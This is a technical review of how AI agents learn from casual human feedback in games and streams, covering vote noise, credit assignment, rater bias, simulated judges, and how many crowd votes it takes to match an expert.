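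About 78% of the evaluations for "jump" had received only noes. A network that predicted −1 every time would be exactly right about all of these, and its average error would look small even though it had learned nothing. To prevent this, the researchers calculated the error separately for the unanimously negative evaluations and for the rest, and gave the two groups equal weight:

$$e = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{-}\frac{|o-\hat o|}{2} + \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{+}\frac{|o-\hat o|}{2}\right)$$

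Here $o$ is the actual vote score and $\hat o$ is the prediction. $N_-$ is the number of unanimously negative evaluations, and $N_+$ is the number that received at least one yes. A network that always predicts −1 has an error of 0 on the first group and close to 1 on the second, so $e$ is close to 0.5. Its error would be at most about 0.22 in a plain average over all evaluations.

The researchers trained each network on a random half of the evaluations and tested it on the other half, repeating this 100 times for each type of robot. As a control, they tested the networks on the same recordings with the vote scores shuffled. If viewers had voted at random, shuffling would have made no difference. As a second control, they tested networks whose connections had random strengths. For both robots, the trained networks had significantly lower error than either control.

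The votes of unpaid strangers therefore carried some information about what the robots had done. Robots given the command "jump" also tended to receive better scores when they spent less time touching the ground, but it is unclear whether the networks relied on this or on something subtler. The 100 tests reused the same evaluations, so their agreement makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers also analysed only "jump", which had far more votes than any other command and is easier to judge than most.

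### Robots that evolved on votes

In the next run, in the summer of 2017, votes did affect the robots. Mahoor and colleagues collected 12,247 yes/no votes and 4,982 likes and dislikes from 550 people over 31 days. The program kept a population of 50 robots and regularly compared two of them. If one had a better balance of yeses over noes and of likes over dislikes, and had not been shown more often, the program replaced the other with a randomly altered copy of the better one. Twitch Plays Robotics' *FAQs* encouraged viewers to like a disobedient robot if it was funny or interesting, because this made the robot less likely to be deleted. The process therefore favoured robots that were entertaining as well as obedient.

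The robots did not obey more commands over time. Mahoor and colleagues think the main reason was that the command kept changing. A robot whose ancestors had evolved to jump would get "no" votes when the crowd asked for something else, and the program would then delete it. The robots also had little information about what a command meant, because they received each one as a single arbitrary number. The numbers for "hop" and "jump" were no more alike than those for "hop" and "stop".

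Predicting the votes worked better than evolving the robots. Mahoor and colleagues trained models on the votes for "move" and "stop". The predictions were better than with shuffled votes for seven of the eight body types they could test. The errors were still fairly large, even though they had made the task easier by using only evaluations with unanimous votes. They also assumed that a robot that got a "no" for "stop" would have received a "yes" for "move".

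Leaving out split votes also removed disagreements about what a command meant. In one chat exchange, a viewer insisted that a robot was walking, not running, and another replied that he ran that way himself.

In a third run, from May 2019 to March 2020, Matthews and Bongard's *Crowd grounding* replaced the yes/no votes with pairwise comparisons. Viewers saw two robots side by side and typed the colour of the more obedient one. The robots also received each word of a command as a word embedding, a list of 300 numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. In principle, a robot that had evolved to obey "jump" could then also obey "hop".

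This run attracted 1,058 people, of whom 827 voted. The stream showed more than two million evaluations, but only 28,409, or 1.2%, received a vote. That is about 100 judged evaluations a day, compared with roughly 340 and 395 yes/no votes a day in the earlier runs. Half of the voters voted six times or fewer, and one person voted 3,963 times.

Matthews and Bongard found weak signs of improvement. Robots whose lineage had survived for more generations tended to receive better votes, with a correlation of 0.126, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Almost 60% of first-generation robots received only negative votes before they died, compared with about 40% of robots whose lineage had lasted at least three generations.

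The deletion rule probably made the votes less useful. The program deleted a robot as soon as another had more wins and fewer losses, so one careless vote could remove a promising new robot before later votes could correct the mistake.

The votes were also spread across too many commands, which left very little feedback for any one skill. Letting viewers ask for anything made the stream more fun, but they proposed 516 different commands in 2017 and 641 in the third run. That averaged about 24 yes/no votes per command in 2017 and 44 judged evaluations per command in the third run, whereas Christiano and colleagues had collected 5,500 comparisons for each of their Atari games. Across all pairs of commands, Matthews and Bongard found no relationship between how similar two commands were in meaning and how similarly robots ranked under them. They found a modest relationship when they kept only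 the comparisons with many votes. They suggest that noise in the rarely judged cases may explain the difference, although viewers might also have favoured commands that suited the robots.

### Feedback from a teammate

People are more likely to give feedback when they depend on the agent. In the game CerealBar, a leader and a follower move around a 3D world collecting sets of matching cards. The leader types instructions, such as which card to pick up, and the follower carries them out. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, had an agent play the follower and gave the human leader two buttons for good and bad feedback. The leader could also press "reboot" to stop an attempt that was going badly, which counted as negative feedback.

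The researchers recruited these leaders through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The leaders had to pass a quiz about the rules, and they earned a bonus for every point their team scored. To reach the better-paid group, they had to give feedback on more than 75% of their instructions. They earned an average of $21.85 an hour. They therefore had good reasons to want a competent follower and to keep giving feedback. They gave feedback on 63.1% of the agent's actions, while Cobot's unpaid users responded to about 5% of its actions.

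For credit assignment, Suhr and Artzi used a simple rule:

$$r_i = \operatorname{sgn} \sum \left\{ f_j \;:\; w_i < u_j - d \le w_{i+1} \right\}$$

Each press $f_j$ is worth +1 or −1. The leader sees action $i$ begin at time $w_i$ and makes press $j$ at time $u_j$. The rule moves every press back by $d = 0.2$ seconds to allow for reaction time, then adds up the presses that fall between the start of one action and the start of the next. The function sgn keeps only the sign of the total, so three negative presses count the same as one.

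Suppose the agent turns left at 10.0 seconds and steps forward at 10.8. If the leader presses "good" at 10.9, the rule counts the press as coming at 10.7, so the turn gets the credit. If the presses for an action cancel out, or there are none, the action gets no reward and the agent doesn't learn from it.

This left more than a third of the actions without a reward. A leader may not know that a turn was wrong until the agent has walked several steps in the new direction. Suhr and Artzi therefore added a propagation rule. An action with no reward of its own takes the reward of the next action that has one, if that action is within the next eight. They made an exception for negative feedback on the decision to stop, because an agent that stops in the wrong place may have walked correctly until then.

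The researchers also wrote rules for common mistakes in the feedback. For example, if a leader pressed "good" when the agent picked up a card that ruined the set, the program threw the example out. After these steps, 82.2% of actions had a reward. The researchers checked 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7% of the rewards were wrong, the same as before propagation.

As in COACH, these rewards changed the policy directly, with no model of the trainer. The agent considered only the immediate reward for each action, and the researchers retrained it from scratch after each round on everything collected so far. Most of that data therefore came from older versions of the agent. To account for this, they multiplied each update by

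$$c = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{then}}(a)$ is the probability that the agent gave the action when it took it, and $\pi_{\text{now}}(a)$ is the probability it gives it now. If the agent used to make a certain wrong turn half the time and now makes it 5% of the time, the update shrinks to a tenth. Without this, updates that punish a mistake would become larger and larger as the mistake became rarer, and could disrupt the training.

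### How much of the improvement came from the players

The main experiment had 11 rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, and cost about $16,000. Before the first round, Suhr and Artzi trained the agent on 8,790 instructions that people had carried out for other people. To measure progress, they asked experienced players from the same paid group to watch 800 of the agent's attempts per round and judge whether it had followed the leader's instruction. They counted every reboot as a failure.

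Accuracy rose from 66.7% in the first round to 82.1% in the last, and the average game score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points. Most of the progress came in the first six rounds. The researchers suspect that their model had reached its limits by then, since they built it without a pretrained language model.

However, the players had also changed. By the end, they gave fewer instructions that involved several cards at once, which were hard for the agent, and referred less often to landmarks such as trees and ponds. Even an agent that had learned nothing would have looked better with these easier instructions.

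To separate the two effects, Suhr and Artzi ran the first agent again alongside the last one, assigning them at random without telling players which one they had. The first agent, unchanged, now reached 70.4%, 3.7 points higher than before. The last agent reached 83.6%. Roughly a fifth of the total 16.9-point rise therefore came from the players and the rest from the agent.

This comparison is a strength of the study, and developers of live games could copy it. A studio that only tracked the rise in its success rate after each update would credit the agent with gains that came from players learning.

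The players' feedback also became more positive. The share of actions that received positive feedback rose from 44.9% to 60.3%, while the share with negative feedback fell from 10.1% to 4.7%. Cobot's most loyal trainers had given less feedback as it improved, but the CerealBar players kept praising their follower. The pay rules probably explain much of the difference, so developers can't count on people who play for fun to be as persistent.

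### What negative feedback and demonstrations added

In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi trained several versions of the agent over five rounds, with 200 games per version in each round. One version learned only from positive feedback, although players could still press "bad" or reboot it. In the fourth round, this version reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the version that learned from both positive and negative feedback. It also received more complaints and reboots from players.

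This result suggests that an agent would learn more slowly if a developer offered only a "like" button to keep the mood friendly. Praise makes an agent repeat what it already does well, while a "no" identifies a particular action to avoid. However, the experiment did not test a like-only interface, and people who can only praise might use praise differently.

The propagation rule mattered less than the researchers had expected. A version without it was about two points behind in the third round but then caught up.

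Another version started with about a quarter of the demonstrations. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, so feedback can improve even a weak agent. But in the first round, players rated only 2% of their games with it positively. Paid players put up with an agent that fails two instructions in three, but unpaid players would probably leave before it improved.

Suhr and Artzi also compared feedback with demonstrations. They trained one version only on records of people following instructions. After each round, they added as many new games between people as the other versions had played with people. Over the three rounds for which they had enough data, this version did about as well as the one that learned from feedback. Button presses were therefore roughly as useful per game as demonstrations, and collecting them did not require a second person to play the follower. It did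 require an agent that could already follow instructions well enough to play with, which the researchers had built using demonstrations.

### Training on what players write

Unpaid players can also supply demonstrations, if making them is part of the fun. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) used a fantasy role-playing game called LIGHT. The game gives a player and an agent a character each, such as a thief, and a place to meet, and they talk in character for six turns each. The agent learned from the players' lines as examples of what to say in that situation. The game scored the players, who did not vote on the agent's lines.

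A model ranked each line a player wrote against a large collection of lines people had written earlier, by how well they fitted the conversation. A line in the top 2,000 earned two stars, one in the top 1,000 earned three, and one in the top 100 earned four. Any other line earned one. The stars counted towards a leaderboard, and a good conversation earned a badge for the character. The score was there mainly to keep people playing. The researchers admit that it was unreliable, because an original line could rank badly for being unexpected.

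*Dialogue in the Wild* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the study, adds that the game ran on Facebook Messenger and that the researchers found players through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in role-playing games. More than 13,000 people played, writing about 231,000 lines in 41,131 conversations, roughly twice as many as the researchers had from 1,052 paid workers who had role-played in the same world.

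The researchers tested the agent by giving it a list of 20 lines and asking it to pick the one a player had written. It chose correctly 81.6% of the time after training only on the paid workers' lines, and 87.6% of the time after two additional rounds of training on players' lines. On conversations between paid workers, its accuracy rose only from 87.1% to 87.7%. The new data therefore helped largely because it resembled what players actually say.

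Players and paid workers wrote differently. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as paid workers and "smiles" 12.9 times as often, but mentioned peasants and fields about half as often. Paid workers were happy to discuss topics such as last year's harvest, so an agent trained only on their lines would have learned to make conversation that players found dull.

Conversations with players were also cheap to collect. Counting only advertising, each line cost a fifth of what the researchers would have paid workers for it. Half of the lines were the agent's own, so each line a person wrote cost about two fifths of the workers' rate. These figures leave out the cost of building a game that people want to play. Still, the researchers estimated that reaching the same accuracy on players' conversations would have cost over eight times as much with paid workers.

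When the researchers compared equal amounts of training data, lines from conversations with more stars were more useful. But removing the lowest-scoring conversations lowered accuracy from 87.06% to 86.69%, and a stricter cut lowered it to 85.38%. The agent could still learn something about how people talk in the game from a half-hearted player's lines, since these are usually still things a person might say. This may not hold for votes, because the agent can learn the wrong thing from a careless vote.

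ParlAI, the project that hosts LIGHT, also lists papers that use it to study agents that pursue quests in the same world and whether agents can stay in character.

### What players showed by leaving

LIGHT's players judged the agent in one way, by deciding after each conversation whether to start another or end the game. Shuster and colleagues recorded these decisions. The game assigned different versions of the agent at random, so the researchers could compare how often people continued after talking to each one. They used these rates to choose between versions, but did not train on them directly.

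Players started another conversation after 68% to 75% of conversations, depending on the version of the agent. Training the agent on players' lines made players slightly more willing to talk to it, raising the rate by 1.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.7. Changes that made the agent less repetitive and less generic each raised the rate by about 2.5 points.

Unexpectedly, a model with about seven times as many parameters did worse, by 3.2 points. To find out why, the researchers paid workers to talk to both models and mark what was wrong with each line. The larger model contradicted itself and strayed off topic less often, and it made fewer mistakes about who or where it was supposed to be. But the workers marked 5.3% of its lines as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% of the smaller model's.

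When the same workers rated how much fun they had, the larger model scored 3.69 and the smaller 3.67. Those ratings would have given a studio no reason to prefer the smaller model. With only about 90 conversations per model, the ratings could easily have missed a small difference. The workers were also paid to finish even dull conversations, while the players could leave.

Leaving is a crude signal because people also stop playing for reasons unrelated to the agent, and it doesn't show which line put them off. It also depends on the rest of the game. When the researchers replaced a single option at the end of each conversation with three ways to carry on, the rate at which players continued rose by 3.3 points with the same model, which is more than the agent gained from learning from its players.

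## How noisy are casual players' judgements, and in what ways?

In the first run of Twitch Plays Robotics, most of the robots that viewers judged got a single vote, so most labels depended on one person. That viewer might have pressed the wrong key, misread the command, looked away at the wrong moment or compared the robot with a better one. Each of these mistakes needs a different remedy. Researchers have measured some of them, mostly with paid raters, because they can ask paid raters to judge the same clips, while players judge whatever happens in front of them. Unpaid players might be more accurate because they care about the game, or less accurate because nobody screens them.

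### How often paid raters pick the worse performance

When a game keeps score, researchers can check people's judgements against it. Brown and colleagues (2019) did this for eight Atari games in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each game, they had 12 recordings of an agent at different stages in training. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two recordings side by side, with a short description of the game's goal, and asked which performance was better. Workers could also answer "Not Sure".

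The researchers collected six answers for each pair and kept the most common one. They dropped a pair if the answers tied or if "Not Sure" was the most common, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 possible pairs in each game. They then trained a reward model on those pairs and used it to train an agent.

| Game | Majority answers that were right | Score of agent trained on workers' answers | Score of agent trained on correct answers | Best recording |
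|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 253 | 221 | 32 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 1,005 | 1,033 | 600 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 655 | 747 | 600 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −13 | −2 | −6 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 2.5 | 0 | 13,235 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 66,082 | 32,346 | 800 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 3,457 | 3,336 | 1,332 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 0.03 | 587 | 84 |

In their main text, Brown and colleagues give the workers' accuracy as 63% to 88%, which *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites as an error rate of 12% to 37%. That range leaves out Enduro, where workers got only 34 of 58 answers right, so the error rate reached 41%. Someone tossing a coin for each pair would get at least 34 right about one time in eight.

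These errors are also those of six workers combined, so a single worker was probably wrong more often than the table suggests. If each worker were right 60% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 75% of the time when there was no tie. Brown and colleagues regarded these labels as close to a worst case, partly because some workers may have clicked at random. The 2018 follow-up to Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments measured error rates of only 5% to 10%, so the choice of judges and clips makes a large difference.

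The error rate alone doesn't predict how well the agent will learn. In Beam Rider, more than a third of the answers were wrong, yet the agent did as well as one trained on correct answers. In Pong, a fifth were wrong, but the agent did much worse. The scores come from the best of three training runs, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. Learning probably depends on which pairs people get wrong as well as how many.

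Brown and colleagues also tested their method with artificial errors, on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. They started with a correct ranking of the recordings and randomly swapped neighbouring ones. The method still worked with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. But these swaps mostly mix up recordings of similar quality, while a real judge can also mistake a terrible performance for a good one.

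### Slips and misunderstandings

Some errors are slips, in which someone knows the right answer but presses the wrong key. The closest measurement of slips among people who were actually playing comes from CerealBar, where about 7% of the rewards were wrong. That figure includes mistakes in assigning feedback to actions, so it isn't a pure slip rate.

A misunderstanding does more harm than a slip because the same person repeats it. *BEDD* has recordings of both, though they show people performing tasks rather than judging them. The paid players had to find a cave in Minecraft and then quit. One recording ends within two seconds, probably because of a stray key press. In 67 others, a player found a cave, explored it, and then left to look for more. If a judge consistently misread a question, collecting more answers from the same judge would only make the wrong label look more certain.

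Questions can also be ambiguous. *BEDD* asked paid raters which of two players seemed more human-like. The researchers later acknowledged that this could mean several things, such as playing like a novice or like an expert, so two raters could understand what they saw equally well and still give opposite answers. If a studio making believable opponents wants to know whether one plays like a beginner, it would do better to ask raters that directly.

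### Clips that don't show enough

A clip can be too short for anyone to judge, as may have happened with the 1.7-second Q*bert clips that Christiano and colleagues used. With longer clips, the verdict may not apply to every part. Brown and colleagues trained their reward model on short excerpts and labelled each one with the verdict on the whole recording. If a good driver crashes once, the excerpt with the crash still counts as good driving.

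This worked for most of the games, but in Enduro the resulting agent scored no points, even when every judgement of the full recordings was correct. The researchers had to train on whole recordings instead, with most of the frames removed. A developer who asks players "Was that a good match?" should therefore be careful about treating the answer as a judgement of each move.

A judge who doesn't know the game well may misjudge the play even with a complete recording. In a strategy game, a player may give up a base to gain time for a decisive attack, and a novice may see only the loss. Novices are likely to err in the same direction, so this is a bias. None of the experiments described here tested skilled and unskilled judges on the same clips, so the size of the effect is unclear.

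The workers did best in Breakout, where the bricks that the agent has destroyed stay gone, so even a newcomer can see which agent is ahead. They did worst in Enduro, where a judge has to notice how many cars the agent has overtaken. Casual players' judgements may therefore be noisier when progress is harder to see, but the Enduro recordings may also have been harder to tell apart for other reasons.

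### The same step, praised and punished

Even judges who see everything correctly may grade the same action differently, depending on what they expect from the agent. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this before designing COACH. They asked paid workers to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible, without stepping on green squares.

The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and +50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

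The researchers had programmed all of the dog's moves, so it did not learn anything. It crossed the grid three times. On the first two crossings it behaved as the worker had been told to expect, and on the third it always took the detour. The researchers then compared the grades for the first step of the third crossing, which was the same step in every group.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean grade | Median grade | Standard deviation |
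|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Workers tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before it and to punish the step otherwise. The grades after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback depends on the agent's current policy, or at least on what the trainer believes that policy to be.

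This supports the idea behind COACH, but the results don't match it exactly. By COACH's reasoning, a step the agent always takes should get a grade of about zero. The alright dog had done nothing new, but workers still gave it an average of −18.3. They may have been punishing it for ignoring two rounds of correction.

A developer could mistake these grades for random noise and wrongly expect them to average out. Suppose that players cheer a pet's hop in March and boo the same hop in June, once the pet can jump. A reward model trained on all the votes together will give the hop a mediocre score, although the players were consistent throughout. The developer can reduce this problem by storing the pet's version with each vote. MacGlashan and colleagues' workers had been told what to expect before they began, so a studio that advertises a cleverer pet may get harsher votes for the same behaviour.

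Grades also varied widely within each group. Among workers whose dog had been bad, the median grade was +24 but the mean was only +9.8, which suggests that a minority punished the step severely, even though everyone in the group had seen the same dog do the same things.

### Boredom and silence

People's expectations change quickly when an agent improves, but their interest can also fade when nothing changes. Cobot's users gave less feedback over time, and it was hard to tell whether they were satisfied or bored. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports that several studies of TAMER found the same pattern, with plenty of feedback early in training and very little later.

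*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment by Knox and colleagues that helps to separate these explanations. They made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback. The trainers responded with more feedback, so at least some of them had still been paying attention. But the agent also performed worse, so a developer would not want to collect votes this way in a game people play for fun.

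Silence can be informative if the developer knows how a particular person gives feedback. Loftin and colleagues designed an algorithm called SABL that learns from the absence of feedback as well as from praise and punishment. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, its model includes the rates at which a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment, and the algorithm can learn these rates.

For example, suppose that Anna praises 80% of right actions but punishes only 10% of wrong ones. She is silent after 20% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, her silence means that it was probably wrong:

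$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

Ben has the opposite habit. He punishes 80% of wrong actions and praises only 10% of right ones, so if he is silent, the action was right with the same probability, 0.82. If Carla has stepped away, she is silent whatever the agent does, so the probability stays at 0.5.

Loftin and colleagues found that their algorithms learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward. But in an experiment, the researchers know the trainer is watching. On the robot stream's third run, only 1.2% of the showings received a vote, and most of the silence probably came from people who were absent or not interested in voting. An algorithm that treated all the silence as approval or disapproval would learn mainly from people who weren't there. In a game, the developer could at least check whether a player was near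 the pet and had recently touched the controls.

Developers can also encourage people to keep voting. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* builds on an earlier finding that trainers gave more feedback, and their agents did better, when the program told them how their agent compared with other people's. In the newer study, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario, and the results again supported the use of competition. These visitors are closer to a casual audience than most paid raters are, but unlike players in the middle of a battle, they had come to the exhibit to train an agent.

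### How far judges of Minecraft agents agreed

Judgements are harder to check on tasks without a score, because no program can determine which judge was right. The BASALT contests, in which teams built agents to find caves, make waterfalls, pen animals and build houses in Minecraft, show how well organisers can assess such tasks using only human judges.

For the first contest, in 2021, eight contractors hired by the organisers made the comparisons. A rating system called TrueSkill turned thousands of their comparisons into a score for each agent and estimated how uncertain each score was. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the results.

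The top three teams ended with average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, well ahead of the fourth at 0.05. Shah and colleagues think a second evaluation could plausibly have ranked the top three differently. The judges could therefore distinguish the top three teams' agents from the rest, but could not necessarily rank those three reliably.

The organisers also ran a public leaderboard during the contest, with a lottery to encourage people to submit judgements. The leaderboard's ranking was completely different from the final one. The organisers attribute this to too few judgements rather than careless judges, but contestants had still been relying on a ranking that gave them little useful information.

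For the 2022 contest, the organisers hired 65 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to *BEDD*, each worker needed at least 10,000 completed jobs, an acceptance rate of at least 99%, and a score of at least 65% on a short quiz about Minecraft. The quiz asked, for instance, what a bed is for and which creatures can hurt a player. The organisers also removed some workers' answers, for example when a worker had answered every task the same way.

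Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that judges called 80% of comparisons a draw in 2021, but only 27% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The screening does not account for all of this drop. The agents had also improved, which made them easier to tell apart, and judges now had to explain each choice in at least 100 characters. The researchers say that the change from contractors to Mechanical Turk may explain the difference.

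A draw can also be the right answer, such as when neither agent builds anything like a house. Forcing the judge to choose a winner in that case would add a random answer to the data.

*BEDD* contains 3,049 comparisons but doesn't report how often two judges agreed on the same pair. The nearest check is the overall ranking, which put two human experts first, with scores of 2.43 and 2.17. The contest's best agent scored 0.73, and an agent that acted at random came last with −1.35. The judges as a group clearly recognised large differences in skill, but it is unknown how reliably a single judge would compare two similar agents.

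### Yes or no, a scale, or a pair

The form of the question affects which errors a judge can make. A yes/no question works best for facts that anyone can see, such as whether a pet's feet left the ground, but it can hide differences in quality. *BEDD* shows that in the waterfall task, the best agent of 2022 created waterfalls almost as often as people did, but judges rated it well below people for where it put the waterfall and for the picture it took. Asking judges only whether the player created a waterfall would have missed both faults.

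A rating scale can record how good something was, but people use scales differently. MacGlashan and colleagues gave every worker the same labelled slider, and the grades within each group still had a standard deviation of more than 20 points. Averaging such grades gives more influence to people who favour the ends of the scale. Half-finished tasks are also hard to score. *BEDD* mentions this as a reason to prefer comparisons, since a judge can say which of two agents got further on a house without scoring either attempt.

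Pairwise comparisons should also be less sensitive to changing expectations, because they show the judge what to compare the behaviour with. A player who would cheer a hop in March and boo it in June may well agree in both months that a jump is better than a hop. The dog experiment did not test this.

The disadvantage is that the resulting scores are meaningful only within the group of agents that the judges compared. Shah and colleagues warn that this makes scores from different years of the contest hard to compare. To find out whether this year's pet is better than last year's, a studio has to include both in the comparisons.

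Comparisons can also be slow. Christiano and colleagues' raters needed three to five seconds to compare a pair of very short clips. The Minecraft judges took about five minutes per pair, because they watched longer videos and answered several questions. The organisers had expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, so the judges earned about $44 an hour. A player who wants to get back to the game won't spend five minutes on a form, even a well-designed one.

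Written comments take even more effort and can be misleading if a program reads only their tone. When the random agent was one of the two players, 63% of the judges' explanations had a positive tone, compared with 65% for a simple agent trained by imitation. That difference was not statistically significant, yet the judges' choices put the imitating agent well ahead. Each explanation covered both players, so some of the praise was probably for the random agent's opponent. The explanations were more useful for spotting careless judges. Milani and colleagues read them by hand to remove low-quality answers and found that this helped a great deal.

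### The simulated judge and what it leaves out

Because human answers are slow and expensive, researchers often test their methods on simulated judges. A common model comes from Lee and colleagues, who published it in 2021 as part of a benchmark called B-Pref. Chhan and colleagues use it to create whole crowds of simulated voters. The model adds two numbers, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that a voter prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$:

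$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R_A}}{e^{\beta R_A} + e^{\beta R_B}}, \qquad R_A = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^A, a_t^A)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward for each step, $H$ is the number of steps in the clip, and $R_B$ is the same sum for clip $B$. The rationality $\beta$ determines how reliably the voter picks the better clip. If the totals differ by 1, the voter picks the better clip 52% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ (the plain formula), and almost always with $\beta = 10$.

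When $\gamma$ is below 1, the voter gives less weight to earlier steps in a clip. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and a clip of 50 steps, the first step has only 37% of the weight of the last. Suppose one clip starts with a jump worth 1, the other ends with a hop worth 0.5, and nothing else happens. A voter with $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$ picks the jump 99% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the same voter picks the hop 78% of the time.

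A third number, $\varepsilon$, is the probability of a slip. If a slip reverses the answer and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a voter who would otherwise be right 73% of the time is right 68% of the time.

Chhan and colleagues draw each voter's $\beta$ between 0.1 and 10, $\gamma$ between 0.98 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.2. They chose these ranges to get error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, roughly matching the 12% to 37% they cite from Brown and colleagues. But the 12% to 37% range is for six workers' combined judgements, after unclear pairs were removed, so the simulated voters may be more accurate than the individual workers.

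The model also assumes that a voter's standard never changes. A simulated voter gives a hop the same value whether the agent previously lay still or jumped. It answers every question, never responds late and never gets bored. It can overlook the start of a clip, but it can't misread the command or miss the point of a clever move. Apart from overlooking the start of clips, most of its errors are random, so collecting more votes removes them more easily than it would remove real players' errors.

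Even perfectly consistent labels can be of little use. In the 2021 Minecraft contest, one team ran out of time and replaced its human judge with simple rules that ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random play, and later clips above earlier ones. Shah and colleagues report that the team's reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy in all four tasks, but that training the agent with it brought no visible improvement. The rules may have contained too little information about what the tasks required. The team left the reward model out of its final entry and came third with an agent that had learned by imitation.

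## How many casual votes are worth one expert's?

The number of ordinary players needed to match one expert depends on how often each player is right and on whether the players tend to make the same mistakes. If the expert can tell nine times out of ten whether a pet jumped properly, matching that might take nine players or forty, or no number might be enough.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge has the same probability $p$ of choosing the correct answer, and the judges' errors are independent. As the crowd grows, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below one half.

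Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the formula for an odd number of judges, which rules out ties. For $n$ judges, the majority is right with probability

$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{(n-1)/2} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{\,n-i}\,(1-p)^i$$

Here $i$ is the number of judges who are wrong, so the formula adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which the wrong judges are outnumbered. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.216 and the chance that exactly one is wrong is 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 11 such judges it is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 about 98%.

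The same formula shows how many votes it takes to match an expert who is right 90% of the time:

| How often each player is right | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5 |
| 70% | 9 |
| 60% | about 40 |
| 55% | about 160 |

Now suppose each player is right only 45% of the time, perhaps because the agent gave up a base for a good reason that most players missed. A majority vote among 11 players is then right 37% of the time, and one among 101 players only about 16%, so the developer would do better to ask one player at random.

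Players can be right more than half the time on average and still be mostly wrong on some kinds of clip. If they are right 90% of the time on easy clips and 30% of the time on hard ones, and half the clips are hard, a single player is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of 101 players gets nearly every easy clip right and nearly every hard clip wrong, so it is right only about 50% of the time. Before adding voters, a developer should check a few clips of each kind against expert labels.

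Sheng and colleagues also considered judges who differ in skill. If three judges are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, slightly less often than the best judge alone. If the figures are 65%, 70% and 75%, the majority is right 78% of the time and beats the best judge. These results assume that every vote counts equally, but a developer who knows which judges are better could give their votes more weight.

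### When viewers make the same mistakes

Condorcet's assumption of independence is the hardest one for a stream audience to meet. The correlation $r$ between two judges measures how far they tend to be right and wrong together. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong on the same clips. Even a small correlation matters a great deal in a large crowd. If every pair of judges has the same correlation, $n$ votes carry about as much information as

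$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.05$, 1,000 viewers are worth about 20 independent judges. Yet nobody would notice a correlation of 0.05 by watching two viewers. If each is wrong 40% of the time, learning that one was wrong raises the chance that the other was wrong only to 43%.

If each vote has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ correlated votes has variance $\sigma^2[1+(n-1)r]/n$, while the average of $m$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the formula for the effective number, $m = n/[1+(n-1)r]$. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, and call the denominator the design effect.

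The correlation between viewers' errors is only a rough guide to the accuracy of their majority vote, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. Suppose 1,000 viewers are each right 60% of the time. On one clip in twenty, they all repeat what the commentator says, and the commentator is also right 60% of the time. On the other clips they judge independently. The correlation is 0.05, but the majority is right about 98% of the time because the copying affects so few clips. If the same correlation comes from a slight link between viewers' errors on every clip, the majority may be right only about 82% of the time, roughly as often as a majority of 20 independent judges.

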